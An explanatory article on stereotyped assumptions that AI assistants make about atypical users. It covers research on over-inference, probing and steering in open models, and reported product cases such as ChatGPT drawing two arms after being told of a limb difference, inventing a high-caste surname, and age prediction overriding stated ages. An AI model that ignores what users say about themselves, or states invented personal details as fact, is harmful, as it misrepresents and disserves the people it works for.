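# Stereotyped assumptions by AI assistants about atypical users

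## What counts as a stereotyped assumption about an atypical user?

People who ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for travel plans, recipes or medical explanations rarely say everything that a good answer depends on, so the assistant fills the gaps with assumptions. Some are based on what most people want, and others on what people of the user's apparent age, gender or background supposedly want. These assumptions suit many users, but they are often wrong for people with unusual wishes, and the assistant sometimes keeps making them even after the user has explained those wishes.

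Suppose a woman asks an assistant to plan a rail trip from Hamburg to Vienna. She says she is 74 and wants the route with the most changes because she enjoys stations. The assistant recommends a direct train, saying she won't have to carry luggage between platforms, and adds a tip about help for older passengers. She replies that changing trains is the point of the trip. The assistant then plans a route with one change and a long layover so that she doesn't have to hurry.

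She is an *atypical user*, a person whose goals, preferences or circumstances differ from those the assistant expects. The direct train reflects a *typical-user default*, an assumption that the user wants what most users want. Language models have other such defaults. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) report in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models making recommendations often fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The tip about help for older passengers is a *demographic inference*. This term covers guesses about which group a user belongs to (by age, gender, ethnicity, disability and so on) and guesses about what the user wants based on that group. Here the woman gave her age herself, and the assistant guessed what it implied. Her remark about stations and her second message were both *contrary signals*, which are statements,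 choices or corrections by the user that count against the assistant's assumption.

Here, "assumption" is shorthand for saying that an answer would suit only a certain kind of user. It doesn't imply that the model internally represents the user as that kind of person. Researchers can partly investigate whether it does by examining the model's internal activity.

### Where the picture of a user comes from

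An assistant makes assumptions about its user before the user types anything. Some of these come from patterns in its training text about people in general. For example, people writing about rail travel describe changing trains as a nuisance far more often than as a treat, and a model that has learned this will plan trips with fewer changes.

Training on people's ratings can also lead an assistant to assume a typical user. Developers show raters pairs of answers to the same request, fit a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and adjust the assistant until its answers score well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooling the ratings aims the assistant at an "average user" who may match no real person. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training favours directness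 for everybody. This position paper argues from how the training works, and its argument explains an assistant's default assumptions better than it explains why an assistant would keep them after a user asks for something unusual. Raters see the request as well as the answers, so they can reward an answer that honours an unusual wish.

The other sources concern the individual, and using them to adapt an assistant's answers to a particular user is called *personalization*. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines the term to cover both information that a system has about someone and information that it can infer.

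An assistant can infer a lot about a user from the current conversation. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) begins with the question of what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests an American user, so the answer is brown, while "colour" suggests a British user and a black and white ball. *Implicit personalization* means tailoring a response to a user's background, inferred from cues such as spelling, hobbies, names or dialect, without the user having asked for it. This is harmless and even helpful in the football example, but the paper also describes a harmful case, in which an assistant tailors educational help to a student's apparent social class.

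A user can also state a profile outright, for example in ChatGPT's "custom instructions", but even a stated profile may involve some interpretation. Akbulut and colleagues gave some of their 992 participants an assistant with a summary of each person's answers to an intake survey. A language model wrote the summaries, and it turned a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale into the phrase "often stays on task".

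Finally, *user memory* consists of the notes about a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It explains on another help page that saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change over time. The user need not write any of this. Since April 2025, a background process has picked out useful information from people's chat histories, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

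Such a record can easily mix what a user said with what a system inferred. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, insist on separating the two. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. She says nothing about her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three. The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 such inferences, which a research tool had generated from the users' own chat histories. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when they had not expected the system to use it. In this small sample, people did not seem to object to being the subject of inferences in general.

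### A first guess, an unsupported claim and a guess that stays put

Complaints about stereotyping by assistants run together three situations that call for different judgments.

One kind of assumption is the reasonable first guess, which an assistant makes when it has no evidence about the individual. Computer scientists have long defended such guesses. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Grundy started every new user with a profile called ANY-PERSON, which predicted middling tastes in almost everything. Each prediction had a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000, and the ratings in ANY-PERSON were very low so that anything specific the user said would replace the predictions.

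Rich prints a session that shows the whole cycle. A user typed the name John Greene, and from "John" the program activated its stereotype of a man, with a taste for thrills and fast plots and little interest in romance. Greene then described himself in single words, one of which was "jewish". From this Grundy inferred an interest in religious questions and suggested a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He said no. Grundy went through its reasons one at a time, asking whether the romance had put him off, or the politics, until it reached the relationship of man to God; he was not interested in that, and the program changed its profile of him. The guess was wrong, but it was open to correction and the correction worked. (The first word Greene had chosen for himself was "unconventional". Grundy replied that it did not know the word.)

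In a second situation, an assistant states an unsupported guess as fact or acts as if it were fact. Grundy did this too. In a sample profile of another user, it gave a rating of 100 to its default assumption that she was American, but the maximum of 1,000 to her gender, which it had inferred from her first name.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) provides the broadest measurement for current models. The study gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things like a birthday gift, a dating profile or a description of the person's apartment. A separate model sorted every claim about the person into one of four classes. *Grounded* claims restate what the person said, and *reasonable* claims go one common-sense step further. *Stereotype* claims attribute the traits of a typical member of a group or occupation to the individual without evidence,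 and *fabricated* claims have no basis. The last two classes make up *over-inference*, meaning claims about the user that go beyond what the user's statements support. For example, if a model is told only that someone is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat that knocked over the coffee, it might add that this person is probably single and enjoys indie rock.

Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were over-inferences. Most of these were fabrications (31% of claims on average) rather than stereotypes (about 10%). The rate reached 59% for tasks such as describing a stranger's apartment, which nobody can do without making things up. It was 27% for concrete tasks such as choosing a gift, which is probably the better guide to everyday advice.

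When asked, models will also guess a user's demographic group from a neutral question. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 such questions and asked who had written them. For "What should I know before going on a cruise?", the guess was a white, well-off, highly educated woman from a city. Across all the questions, most models leaned towards men, and almost always towards white, urban and educated writers. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, whereas GPT-5 almost always declined. Because the prompt asked for a guess, the results show how readily models guess on request and are weaker evidence about what they presume when nobody asks.

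An assistant may also keep a guess after the user has given a contrary signal, as with the trip to Vienna. What follows is mainly about this kind of guess. The woman has already done the one thing a user can do to prevent the error, and the assistant's default can no longer be defended on the usual grounds that it had nothing better to go on.

A bad answer shows that an assistant has kept a stereotyped assumption only if the user gave evidence against that assumption beforehand and the assistant could have done what the user wanted. A man who states his gender has contradicted a guess that he is a woman, but has said nothing about his taste in films. If a user wants a train journey with many changes, an assistant that mentions the direct train but then sets out a route with six changes has not kept its assumption.

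Above all, identifying a stereotyped assumption requires a comparison. Jin and colleagues test for implicit personalization with paired prompts that ask the same thing in the styles of two different groups. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to 50 five-turn dialogue scenarios in which the assistant's turns stay fixed and only the identity cues in the user's messages vary. These designs can establish that a cue changes the answer, but not whether the assistant keeps a guess after the user corrects it, because they include no corrections.

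Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulate users who either state a demographic group at the start or do not, and then talk about either neutral things (bread, water, watching films) or things that people associate with some group. The key test is when the stated group and the topic clash, as when a user says he is a man and then discusses clothing design. The neutral conversations with a stated identity provide a baseline, because a model might lose track of the man's gender even when he talks about bread. Only the additional loss when he discusses clothing design counts as stereotyping. Neplenbroek and colleagues say that a model should retain an identity the user has stated and stay neutral about one the user has not.

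Assumptions about preferences have to be tested differently, because a person's stated identity does not determine what they like. Van Steenkiste and Linzen use simulated travellers whose tastes the researchers set in advance, and who reveal their choice of flight in each of five rounds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, then shows how much the assistant should have changed its guess.

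### Atypical does not mean minority

Being an atypical user is different from belonging to a minority group, although the two overlap because raters and training text represent some populations much better than others. A white, middle-aged, university-educated man who wants his holiday planned around sewage works belongs to the groups that models assume by default, but a holiday plan based on those defaults won't suit him. An assistant's demographic inferences may fit a member of a small religious community rather well if that person's tastes are the ones outsiders expect.

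Gârbacea points out that one person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at the same time. If 60% of people are on the majority side of each of these three preferences, and the preferences are independent, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, are on the majority side of all three. The other 78% are atypical in at least one respect. Real preferences are correlated, so the true figure would differ, but most people will be atypical for some request or other.

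The invented people in Sun and colleagues' study illustrate the distinction. A third of them defy expectations, like the male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and a third conform, like the female nurse who enjoys yoga. All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about the unconventional group, 37.0% compared with 44.8%. A surprising fact may make a model less likely to fill in the rest of a stereotype. However, the rate includes unsupported claims that happen to be true, so it doesn't show which group was the subject of more false claims.

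### Why assistants cannot simply stop guessing

An assistant that made no assumptions would have to ask a woman in Hamburg asking about travel to Vienna whether she wanted to travel by day, whether she minded tunnels, and whether she meant Vienna in Austria. Rich (1983) observed in *Users are individuals* that people do not want to answer a long list of questions before they can start, especially if they will use the system only a few times. Rich proposed starting from a good guess and revising it as the person reveals more.

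Guessing also works fairly often. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three models on requirements that their instructions left out, such as opening with a summary, and found that on average the models reliably met 41.1% of them. But rewording the instructions could change which requirements a model met.

When missing information matters, assistants can ask for it instead of making an assumption, but they tend not to. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an analysis of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than language models to ask a follow-up question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found the same tendency in more recent systems. It tested research agents, which search for sources and write reports, on requests with key information missing. Most often the agents went ahead with no sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually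 stated an assumption and carried on. A silent assumption is harder for the user to catch than a stated one, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that one made early in a conversation affects every later turn and may surface only in the final answer.

Atypical users fare worse because of what people leave out of their requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to omit what seems obvious to them. An assistant's defaults mostly match what seems obvious to a typical user but not what seems obvious to an atypical one, and neither the user nor the assistant has a reason to notice the mismatch.

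Rich argued in 1979 that people seldom mention a trait that others would expect, so a trait they do mention is probably different from the norm. An unusual wish that a user states is therefore especially good evidence of what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* describes a similar principle for ordinary conversation, proposed by the linguist Stephen Levinson. Listeners take a plain description to mean the stereotypical case and an abnormal one to mean that something is out of the ordinary, and they drop the default reading when it does not fit. By that standard, an assistant can assume that a user who asks for "a train to Vienna" wants the direct service, but not if the user asks for "the route with the most changes, because I enjoy stations."

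## Which cases have been reported in products people use?

In the summer of 2025, Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer for Australia, uploaded a full-length photograph of herself to ChatGPT to get a better headshot. She specified that her left arm ends below the elbow. ChatGPT returned pictures of a woman with two arms, or with a metal device in place of the missing part, and rewording the request produced much the same results. Rufo (2025) reported the case for BBC News that October in *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases*.

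Smith's own essay for TIME, *When AI Erased My Disability*, describes an earlier stage. ChatGPT first gave her a polished professional portrait and a holiday scene, both showing her with two arms. She then explicitly mentioned her disability in the prompt, and the pictures still did not show her as she is. Two arms might have been a reasonable guess at first, since most people have them, but not after she had told ChatGPT about her disability. Even the first pictures would be harder to excuse if she had already supplied the photograph, but the two accounts leave that unclear.

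The metal prosthesis is a different mistake from the second arm. Some of what Smith wrote had evidently affected the picture, but the result was a stock image of an amputee. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports that eight focus groups with 25 disabled people also found that image generators kept producing the same reductive archetypes for each disability. Participants complained about how much they had to work on their prompts to get more varied images. A system that doesn't assume a typical user can evidently still stereotype the user's group.

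When Smith asked ChatGPT why the picture was so hard to make, it replied that it didn't have enough data to work with. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a chatbot explains its own failures the same way it writes any other answer, normally without access to the image generator's training data or a record of what went wrong. Many articles blame AI failures on unrepresentative data, so ChatGPT would probably have given this explanation whether or not it was true. The explanation may be correct, and it is consistent with OpenAI telling the BBC that it was adding more diverse examples to reduce bias. But the generator could also have seen enough such pictures and still failed to connect the words "left" and "below the elbow" with the correct part of the body.

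In early October, after the BBC had asked about the failure, Smith tried again and got a picture that showed her arm accurately. OpenAI said it had recently "made meaningful improvements" to its image model. The timing doesn't show that the BBC's question prompted the change, and one success doesn't mean it will work for other people with limb differences. The success also makes the earlier failures harder to classify. ChatGPT's image model may have been unable to draw such an arm until the autumn, rather than applying an assumption despite what Smith told it, and she had no way to tell which was happening.

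Naomi Bowman, who has sight in one eye, asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a photograph. Rufo reports that it changed her face completely and evened out her eyes, even when she explained that she had an eye condition and told it to leave her face alone. She was still having the problem when the BBC published its article. Her request was simpler than Smith's, which required the system to draw something rare in pictures, because she only needed it to leave her face as it was. Still, a generator that redraws the whole photograph may alter anybody's face, and people with symmetrical eyes may not notice. To find out whether Bowman's condition made the problem worse, someone would have to run the same edit on many faces and measure how much each one changed.

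### A smoothed face and an invented surname

Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes a similar alteration. Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales, found a picture of herself with smooth skin in a workplace newsletter. She has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes the skin grow too quickly and blister, and the edited picture no longer showed the redness or the hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the images. Canva, which makes design software, said that it does not automatically retouch photos and was looking into the case. Nobody has established the cause. Morgan was not using the tool herself, so she could not have told it about her condition.

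Tech Times UK also reports a separate test by BBC Wales, which gave five assistants photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". In the first round, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini refused to edit a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok continued. The instruction invites such edits because it leaves the tool to decide what "normal" means. It also doesn't say that the person wants to keep a scar, so the test can't show whether these tools would override someone who did. But the edits left clothing and hair unchanged, so by October 2026 at least some tools could alter one part of a picture and leave the rest alone, as Bowman had wanted.

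Text assistants can make the same kind of substitution. In March 2025 Dhiraj Singha, who was applying for postdoctoral fellowships in sociology in Bengaluru, asked ChatGPT to polish the English in his application. *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias*, Christopher's investigation for MIT Technology Review, reports that ChatGPT also gave him the surname Sharma. The application did not contain his surname, and ChatGPT apparently guessed one from the "s" in his email address. Indians associate Sharma with privileged high castes, whereas Singha signals that its bearer is a Dalit, a member of the castes that have suffered the worst oppression.

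Singha had not told ChatGPT his name, so this guess did not contradict him. But ChatGPT wrote an unsupported guess into a formal document as fact, where a careful human editor would have left a gap or asked. Singha attributed this to how ChatGPT determines who counts as normal, "by considering what is most likely or most probable".

An assistant can also drop a caste marker that is already in the text, which is closer to what happened to Smith. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) found that models differ in how often they do this. Grok was more likely to keep both the surname and the Dalit marker for people called Rohan, Anjali and Sita, and to present caste as relevant expertise instead of removing it.

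### How ChatGPT's age prediction works

Nobody seems to have intended the result in the cases so far, but OpenAI designed ChatGPT's age prediction to be able to outweigh what a user says.

OpenAI set out its plan for age prediction in September 2025 and announced on 20 January 2026 that it was introducing the system on ChatGPT's consumer plans. A separate model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18, so the demographic inference applies to the whole account rather than to a single answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user has stated. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics the person talks about. The stated age alone doesn't determine the classification,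 and OpenAI warns that the system may class an account as a teenager's even though its owner gave a date of birth at sign-up. If OpenAI lacks information or isn't confident about the person's age, it applies the under-18 version of ChatGPT.

At first this mainly meant that ChatGPT reduced exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, material promoting extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. Since August 2026, under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version of the product. If a user appears to be trying to shortcut homework, this version can steer them towards Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of simply giving the solution. It also issues break reminders and avoids using romantic language or suggesting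 that it has feelings. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that users get this version by default "if we predict you're under 18, or you've told us so".

Users who say they are between 13 and 17 therefore get the teen version on their word alone, while users who say they are adults may still get it.

OpenAI says its age predictions can change over time, so an account can be moved into ChatGPT for Teens even after its owner has used the adult version. The account stays active, and the owner receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. The settings page shows the account's category but does not let the user edit the date of birth.

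An adult who objects has to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. It deletes these within seven days and does not pass them to OpenAI, which receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms that the person is 18 or older, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that account's age. People can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

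In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. But according to the current help page, adults can verify their age at any time if a later prediction has reclassified their account, while in other situations users have to check whether the option is available. A fault in the mobile apps currently makes "Verify age" appear even on accounts that can't use it, so OpenAI advises people to check in a web browser.

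### Complaints and error rates

Adults began complaining while OpenAI was still testing its age-detection system. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that more than a few adult subscribers were put in teen mode. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage topics may trigger the mode, even for longtime Pro subscribers. An atypical user, such as an adult who goes back to school and studies algebra after midnight, could be misclassified this way. Many of the complaints were more about having to prove their age than about the restrictions. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," wrote one Reddit user, and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for one. TechRadar does not say how many people were affected.

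These reports give an error rate only for the opposite mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites the same Journal report, so the two articles amount to one source. The figure dates from March 2026 or earlier and may no longer hold.

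Neither article gives a rate for adults whom the system takes for minors, and OpenAI's announcements and help page give no rate for that error or for minors taken for adults. Even a 1% error rate would put one million of every 100 million adult users in the teen version. If OpenAI requires stronger evidence before it classes someone as a minor, fewer adults end up in the teen version, but more teenagers are treated as adults.

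A test by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, suggests that ChatGPT may already be treating many minors as adults. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT took this into account in conversation, replying at one point that people can be at "wildly different stages of growing" at 13, but the accounts stayed in the adult category. A week may be too short for a system that looks at patterns of use over time, and the adult testers may have seemed adult in other ways. Still, the test shows that a user's statement can shape a chatbot's answers without changing the category the product has assigned them.

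### When a user's word may be false

Smith and an adult stuck in teen mode both complain that they told ChatGPT something true about themselves and it acted as if they hadn't. But Smith's statement is better evidence. Hardly anyone with two arms would tell an image generator that they have one, while a 15-year-old who wants the adult version has an obvious reason to claim to be 20. And if someone did lie about having one arm, the resulting picture would rarely hurt anybody.

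How far an assistant should defer to a user's statement depends on how often people for whom it is false would say the same thing. In an invented example, an account's activity suggests a 50% chance that its owner is a minor. All adults give an adult age, and so do 80% of minors with accounts like this one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an owner who gives an adult age is a minor is still 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%. If only 5% of minors lied, the chance would fall to about 5%.

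It also depends on what happens if the assistant is wrong. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) ranks teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when these principles conflict. The company concedes that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and accepts that some adults will have to prove theirs. On this view, an adult mistaken for a teenager loses some features until they verify their age, while a teenager mistaken for an adult might see material about self-harm at a dangerous moment.

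That reasoning justifies not taking a stated age at face value, but it doesn't necessarily justify everything the system does after predicting that a user is a minor. The case for keeping a possible 15-year-old away from sexual role play is much stronger than the case for sending a possible adult homework reminders, yet the same classification now triggers both. Adults who are misclassified also have to correct the mistake themselves, and the proof OpenAI accepts is a selfie or an identity document, which some reasonably don't want to give to a company they have never dealt with.

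Critics disagree on a remedy. The Reddit users wanted something less invasive, whereas Fowler wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before anyone gets access, which could mean every adult has to prove their age. OpenAI's approach falls between these and may well be a sensible compromise, but outsiders can't judge that while the company publishes no figure for the adults it misclassifies.

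The two cases therefore need different remedies. Smith needed a model that could do what she asked, and OpenAI agreed that it should. An adult in teen mode may need stronger proof of age or a different policy. A more accurate model would make such cases rarer, but OpenAI still wouldn't have to accept what users say about their age.

### What reported cases can and cannot show

A single credible case is enough to show that something happens. Smith's and Bowman's accounts show that, in 2025, people using an ordinary product explained an unusual fact about themselves and got results that ignored it. The evidence for age prediction does not depend on anecdotes, because OpenAI states that a prediction can override a date of birth. The number of adults affected is unknown.

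Reported cases can't show how often assistants make these mistakes, because nobody counts the times they get it right. Someone who explains a limb difference and gets an accurate picture on the first attempt has no reason to contact the BBC. Journalists also prefer striking stories, and Smith, a former Paralympian who works as an accessibility consultant, was better placed than most to get hers published. Both effects make failures look more common than they are. Other failures go unnoticed, which makes them look rarer than they are. Singha was almost certain to notice a wrong surname on his own application, but a user may never notice that an assistant has planned a holiday to suit someone else's tastes.

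The reports also don't reliably show what caused a failure. They rarely give the full wording of every prompt, and image generators can produce different pictures from the same prompt. Products also change. By the time Rufo's article appeared, ChatGPT could make the picture it had failed to make in the summer. Measuring how often assistants ignore what users say about themselves requires many trials with the same wording and a comparison group, as in experiments on stated identity.

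## Does an assistant give way when the user says otherwise?

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on three small open models: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Simulated users said they belonged to one group, then talked about things that people associate with another. The models mostly retained what users had said about themselves. For some groups, the later topics outweighed the introduction, though this appeared far more often in the models' internal activity than in their answers.

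### A man who talks about clothing design

Each conversation opens with an introduction, such as "Hi, I'm a man", followed by six rounds in which the user mentions something and asks for advice. The researchers filled templates with 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits taken from 141 social science articles and an existing test of bias. These items are stereotypically associated with 13 groups, which cover age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. For example, miso soup is associated with Asian users, beer with men and going to the mall with teenagers.

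In 7,500 of the 14,000 conversations, the user's introduction conflicts with the stereotype suggested by the topics. These conversations cover 30 pairings, such as a man with interests stereotyped as female, with 250 conversations for each. The other 6,500 conversations are comparisons, in which the topics are neutral or the user states no group.

Models often decline to answer when a user asks "What is my gender?", so the researchers also examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. A *linear probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict some fact. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on the introductions alone, followed by the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or the age, race and so on). In the later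 layers, the probes identified without error which group the user had named, or that the user had named none. The researchers then applied the probes at four points in each conversation.

*Surprisal* measures how unexpected a word is, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. The researchers checked which group's name had the lowest surprisal, and therefore the highest probability, after the same unfinished sentence.

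They also asked questions a user might ask. One was direct ("What is my gender?"), and there were five indirect ones for each attribute, such as a request for a story about the user's favourite hobby. A program then searched the answers for words that name a group.

### How often the stated identity lasted

When users kept to neutral topics, Llama's probes still identified the stated group in more than 90% of conversations after six rounds, for all four attributes. Gemma's did so in 87% of conversations for age and at least 94% for the other three attributes. OLMo's rates were lower, at 67% for age and 44% for gender.

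Some results would look much more dramatic without these baselines. OLMo's probe classed 91.4% of self-described teenagers with children's interests as children, but it also classed 65.4% of teenagers who discussed neutral topics that way.

The table gives results for some of the pairings after six rounds. The last column shows how often answers to indirect questions named only the stereotyped group.

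| Model | Stated group | Interests stereotyped as | Probe gives stated group | Probe gives stereotyped group | Answers naming stereotyped group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Woman | Male | 55.0% | 38.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama | Man | Female | 60.6% | 28.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama | White | Asian | 43.1% | 54.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma | Man | Female | 55.8% | 41.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Female | 37.1% | 59.8% | 26.3% |
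| Gemma | Black | Asian | 34.1% | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | Black | White | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo | Man | Female | 42.2% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The 38.6% for Llama is its highest rate of wrong gender classifications. With neutral topics, the same probe classified self-described women as men only 0.4% of the time, so the topics account for nearly all of these errors. The effect was stronger in Gemma. Its probe gave the stereotyped group more often than the user's stated group for non-binary users, for white users with interests stereotyped as Asian, Black or Hispanic, and for nearly everyone with interests stereotyped as Asian or Hispanic.

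Stating an identity still helped. When users talked about things stereotypically associated with Hispanic people without saying who they were, Gemma's probe classified them as Hispanic 89.0% of the time. That fell to 59.1% when they had introduced themselves as white.

A model can also lose track of a user's identity without adopting the stereotype. OLMo's probe readings for men fell from 81.2% with neutral topics to 42.2% with female-stereotyped ones, but the probe never classed these men as women.

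Interests stereotyped as white had far less effect on Gemma's probe than those stereotyped for other races. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children significantly changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with white users did not in any of them. Perhaps the models associate stereotypically white interests less strongly with any particular group.

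### What the user would see

Direct questions almost never brought out the stereotype. When a user's stated identity clashed with the stereotype associated with their topics, Gemma never answered "What is my race?" or equivalent questions with the stereotyped group alone, but it named the user's stated group less often. It correctly told 71.6% of self-described Black users their race after neutral topics, but only 18.0% after Hispanic-stereotyped topics.

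In answers to indirect questions, only Gemma consistently shifted towards the stereotyped group, and only for gender. Depending on the pairing, 7.8% to 26.3% of its answers named only the wrong gender, an increase of 7.8 to 20.3 percentage points over neutral conversations. Results were worst for non-binary users. Llama made isolated errors, most often with white users who had Hispanic-stereotyped interests, whom it treated as Hispanic in 11.4% of answers.

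These figures probably leave out some stereotyping, because the program counted only words that name a group. Gemma sometimes suggested a lunar new year festival to self-described Asian users without mentioning that they were Asian, and Llama sometimes answered self-described Hispanic users partly in Spanish, but the program would count neither. The researchers had a good reason to be strict, since the topics the user had raised may be enough to explain a festival suggestion, but the visible results therefore measure outright misidentification better than slanted advice.

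The experiment also differs from the trip to Vienna in that none of its users corrects a mistake. They state their group at the start and then spend six rounds on topics that suggest a different one, whereas the woman in Hamburg objected to a plan she had just read. A correction that comes last and addresses a specific error might influence the assistant more.

The form of the statement may matter as well. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels, and found that the conclusions varied with the cue. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) examines models that process speech, where the voice carries cues to age and gender. A speaker would therefore keep supplying those cues even while correcting the assistant's guess.

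### What an internal trace proves

In the table, Gemma's probe classifies two thirds of Black users with Asian-stereotyped interests as Asian, yet Gemma never calls them Asian in its answers. A probe reading can't establish that Gemma believes one thing and says another.

The probes were trained on introductions, and their readings can be badly wrong on ordinary conversation. When users gave no age and talked about neutral things, Gemma's age probe classed all of them as children. Yet only about 0.2% of Gemma's answers to indirect questions about age named a child's age group, so the probe wasn't picking up a conclusion about the user that Gemma was acting on.

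Something similar may explain part of the gender results. A probe that has learned to tell "I'm a woman" from "I'm a man" may also respond to mentions of clothing design just because they produce activations similar to those for "I'm a woman". Likewise, a person who hears "clothing design" may think of women without concluding that the speaker is a woman.

The two internal measures also disagree. Among Llama's white users with Asian-stereotyped interests, the probe predicted "Asian" more often than "white", while "white" had the lowest surprisal in every conversation. But "white" also had the lowest surprisal in 99.6% of neutral conversations where users hadn't mentioned race, so that result is weak evidence about memory. The reverse happened for Asian users with Hispanic-stereotyped interests, where the probe predicted "Asian" 99.0% of the time but "Hispanic" had the lowest surprisal in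 84.0% of conversations. Llama's answers named the stated group in most cases for both pairings, so neither measure reliably predicted the answers users would see.

To show that an internal trace affects an answer, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* comes closer to this. The researchers compared a model's activations in a neutral chat with those in a matched chat containing demographic cues. The bigger the difference, the more the film recommendations tended to shift, with a correlation of up to 0.87. They then removed the direction associated with race from the activations of one model, Qwen3-8B. At the strongest setting, the share of race-associated films fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, whereas removing a random direction changed almost nothing.

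That is good evidence that activity of this sort can drive recommendations. It is weaker evidence that the model has inferred the user's race, because the cues also introduce a topic. A chat about Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black families without any guess about the user. The researchers acknowledge this and cite later work by Neplenbroek and others in which the topic of real conversations could be the main cause of changes in the output.

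An internal trace of a stereotype therefore suggests that the stereotype could surface if the user asked a different question. The evidence is strongest for gender in Gemma, where the probe readings and the answers moved in the same direction.

### Steering the model back

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by changing their internal activations, a technique called *steering*. The weights of a trained probe define a direction in the model's activations, such as the one associated with "man". The researchers multiplied these weights by a chosen strength and added the result to the activations in ten of the later layers while the model was answering. If the user had said he was a man, they steered towards "man", regardless of what he talked about afterwards.

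Steering worked well for Gemma and OLMo. Gemma's answers to men with female-stereotyped interests named only the right gender 81.4% of the time, up from 46.4%, and no longer named only the wrong one. OLMo's answers to women with male-stereotyped interests went from 26.2% to 91.7% correct. The paper's overall summary, that the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, slightly overstates the detailed results, which include figures as low as 52.8% for Llama with non-binary users. Llama also named these users' gender slightly less often after steering than before.

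The strength has to be chosen carefully. In one example, the researchers raised it step by step while Gemma wrote a story about a male user's favourite hobby. At more than twice the strength they settled on, the man was sitting in his "working son", apparently a chair, and eventually the story became repetitive phrases about a successful son.

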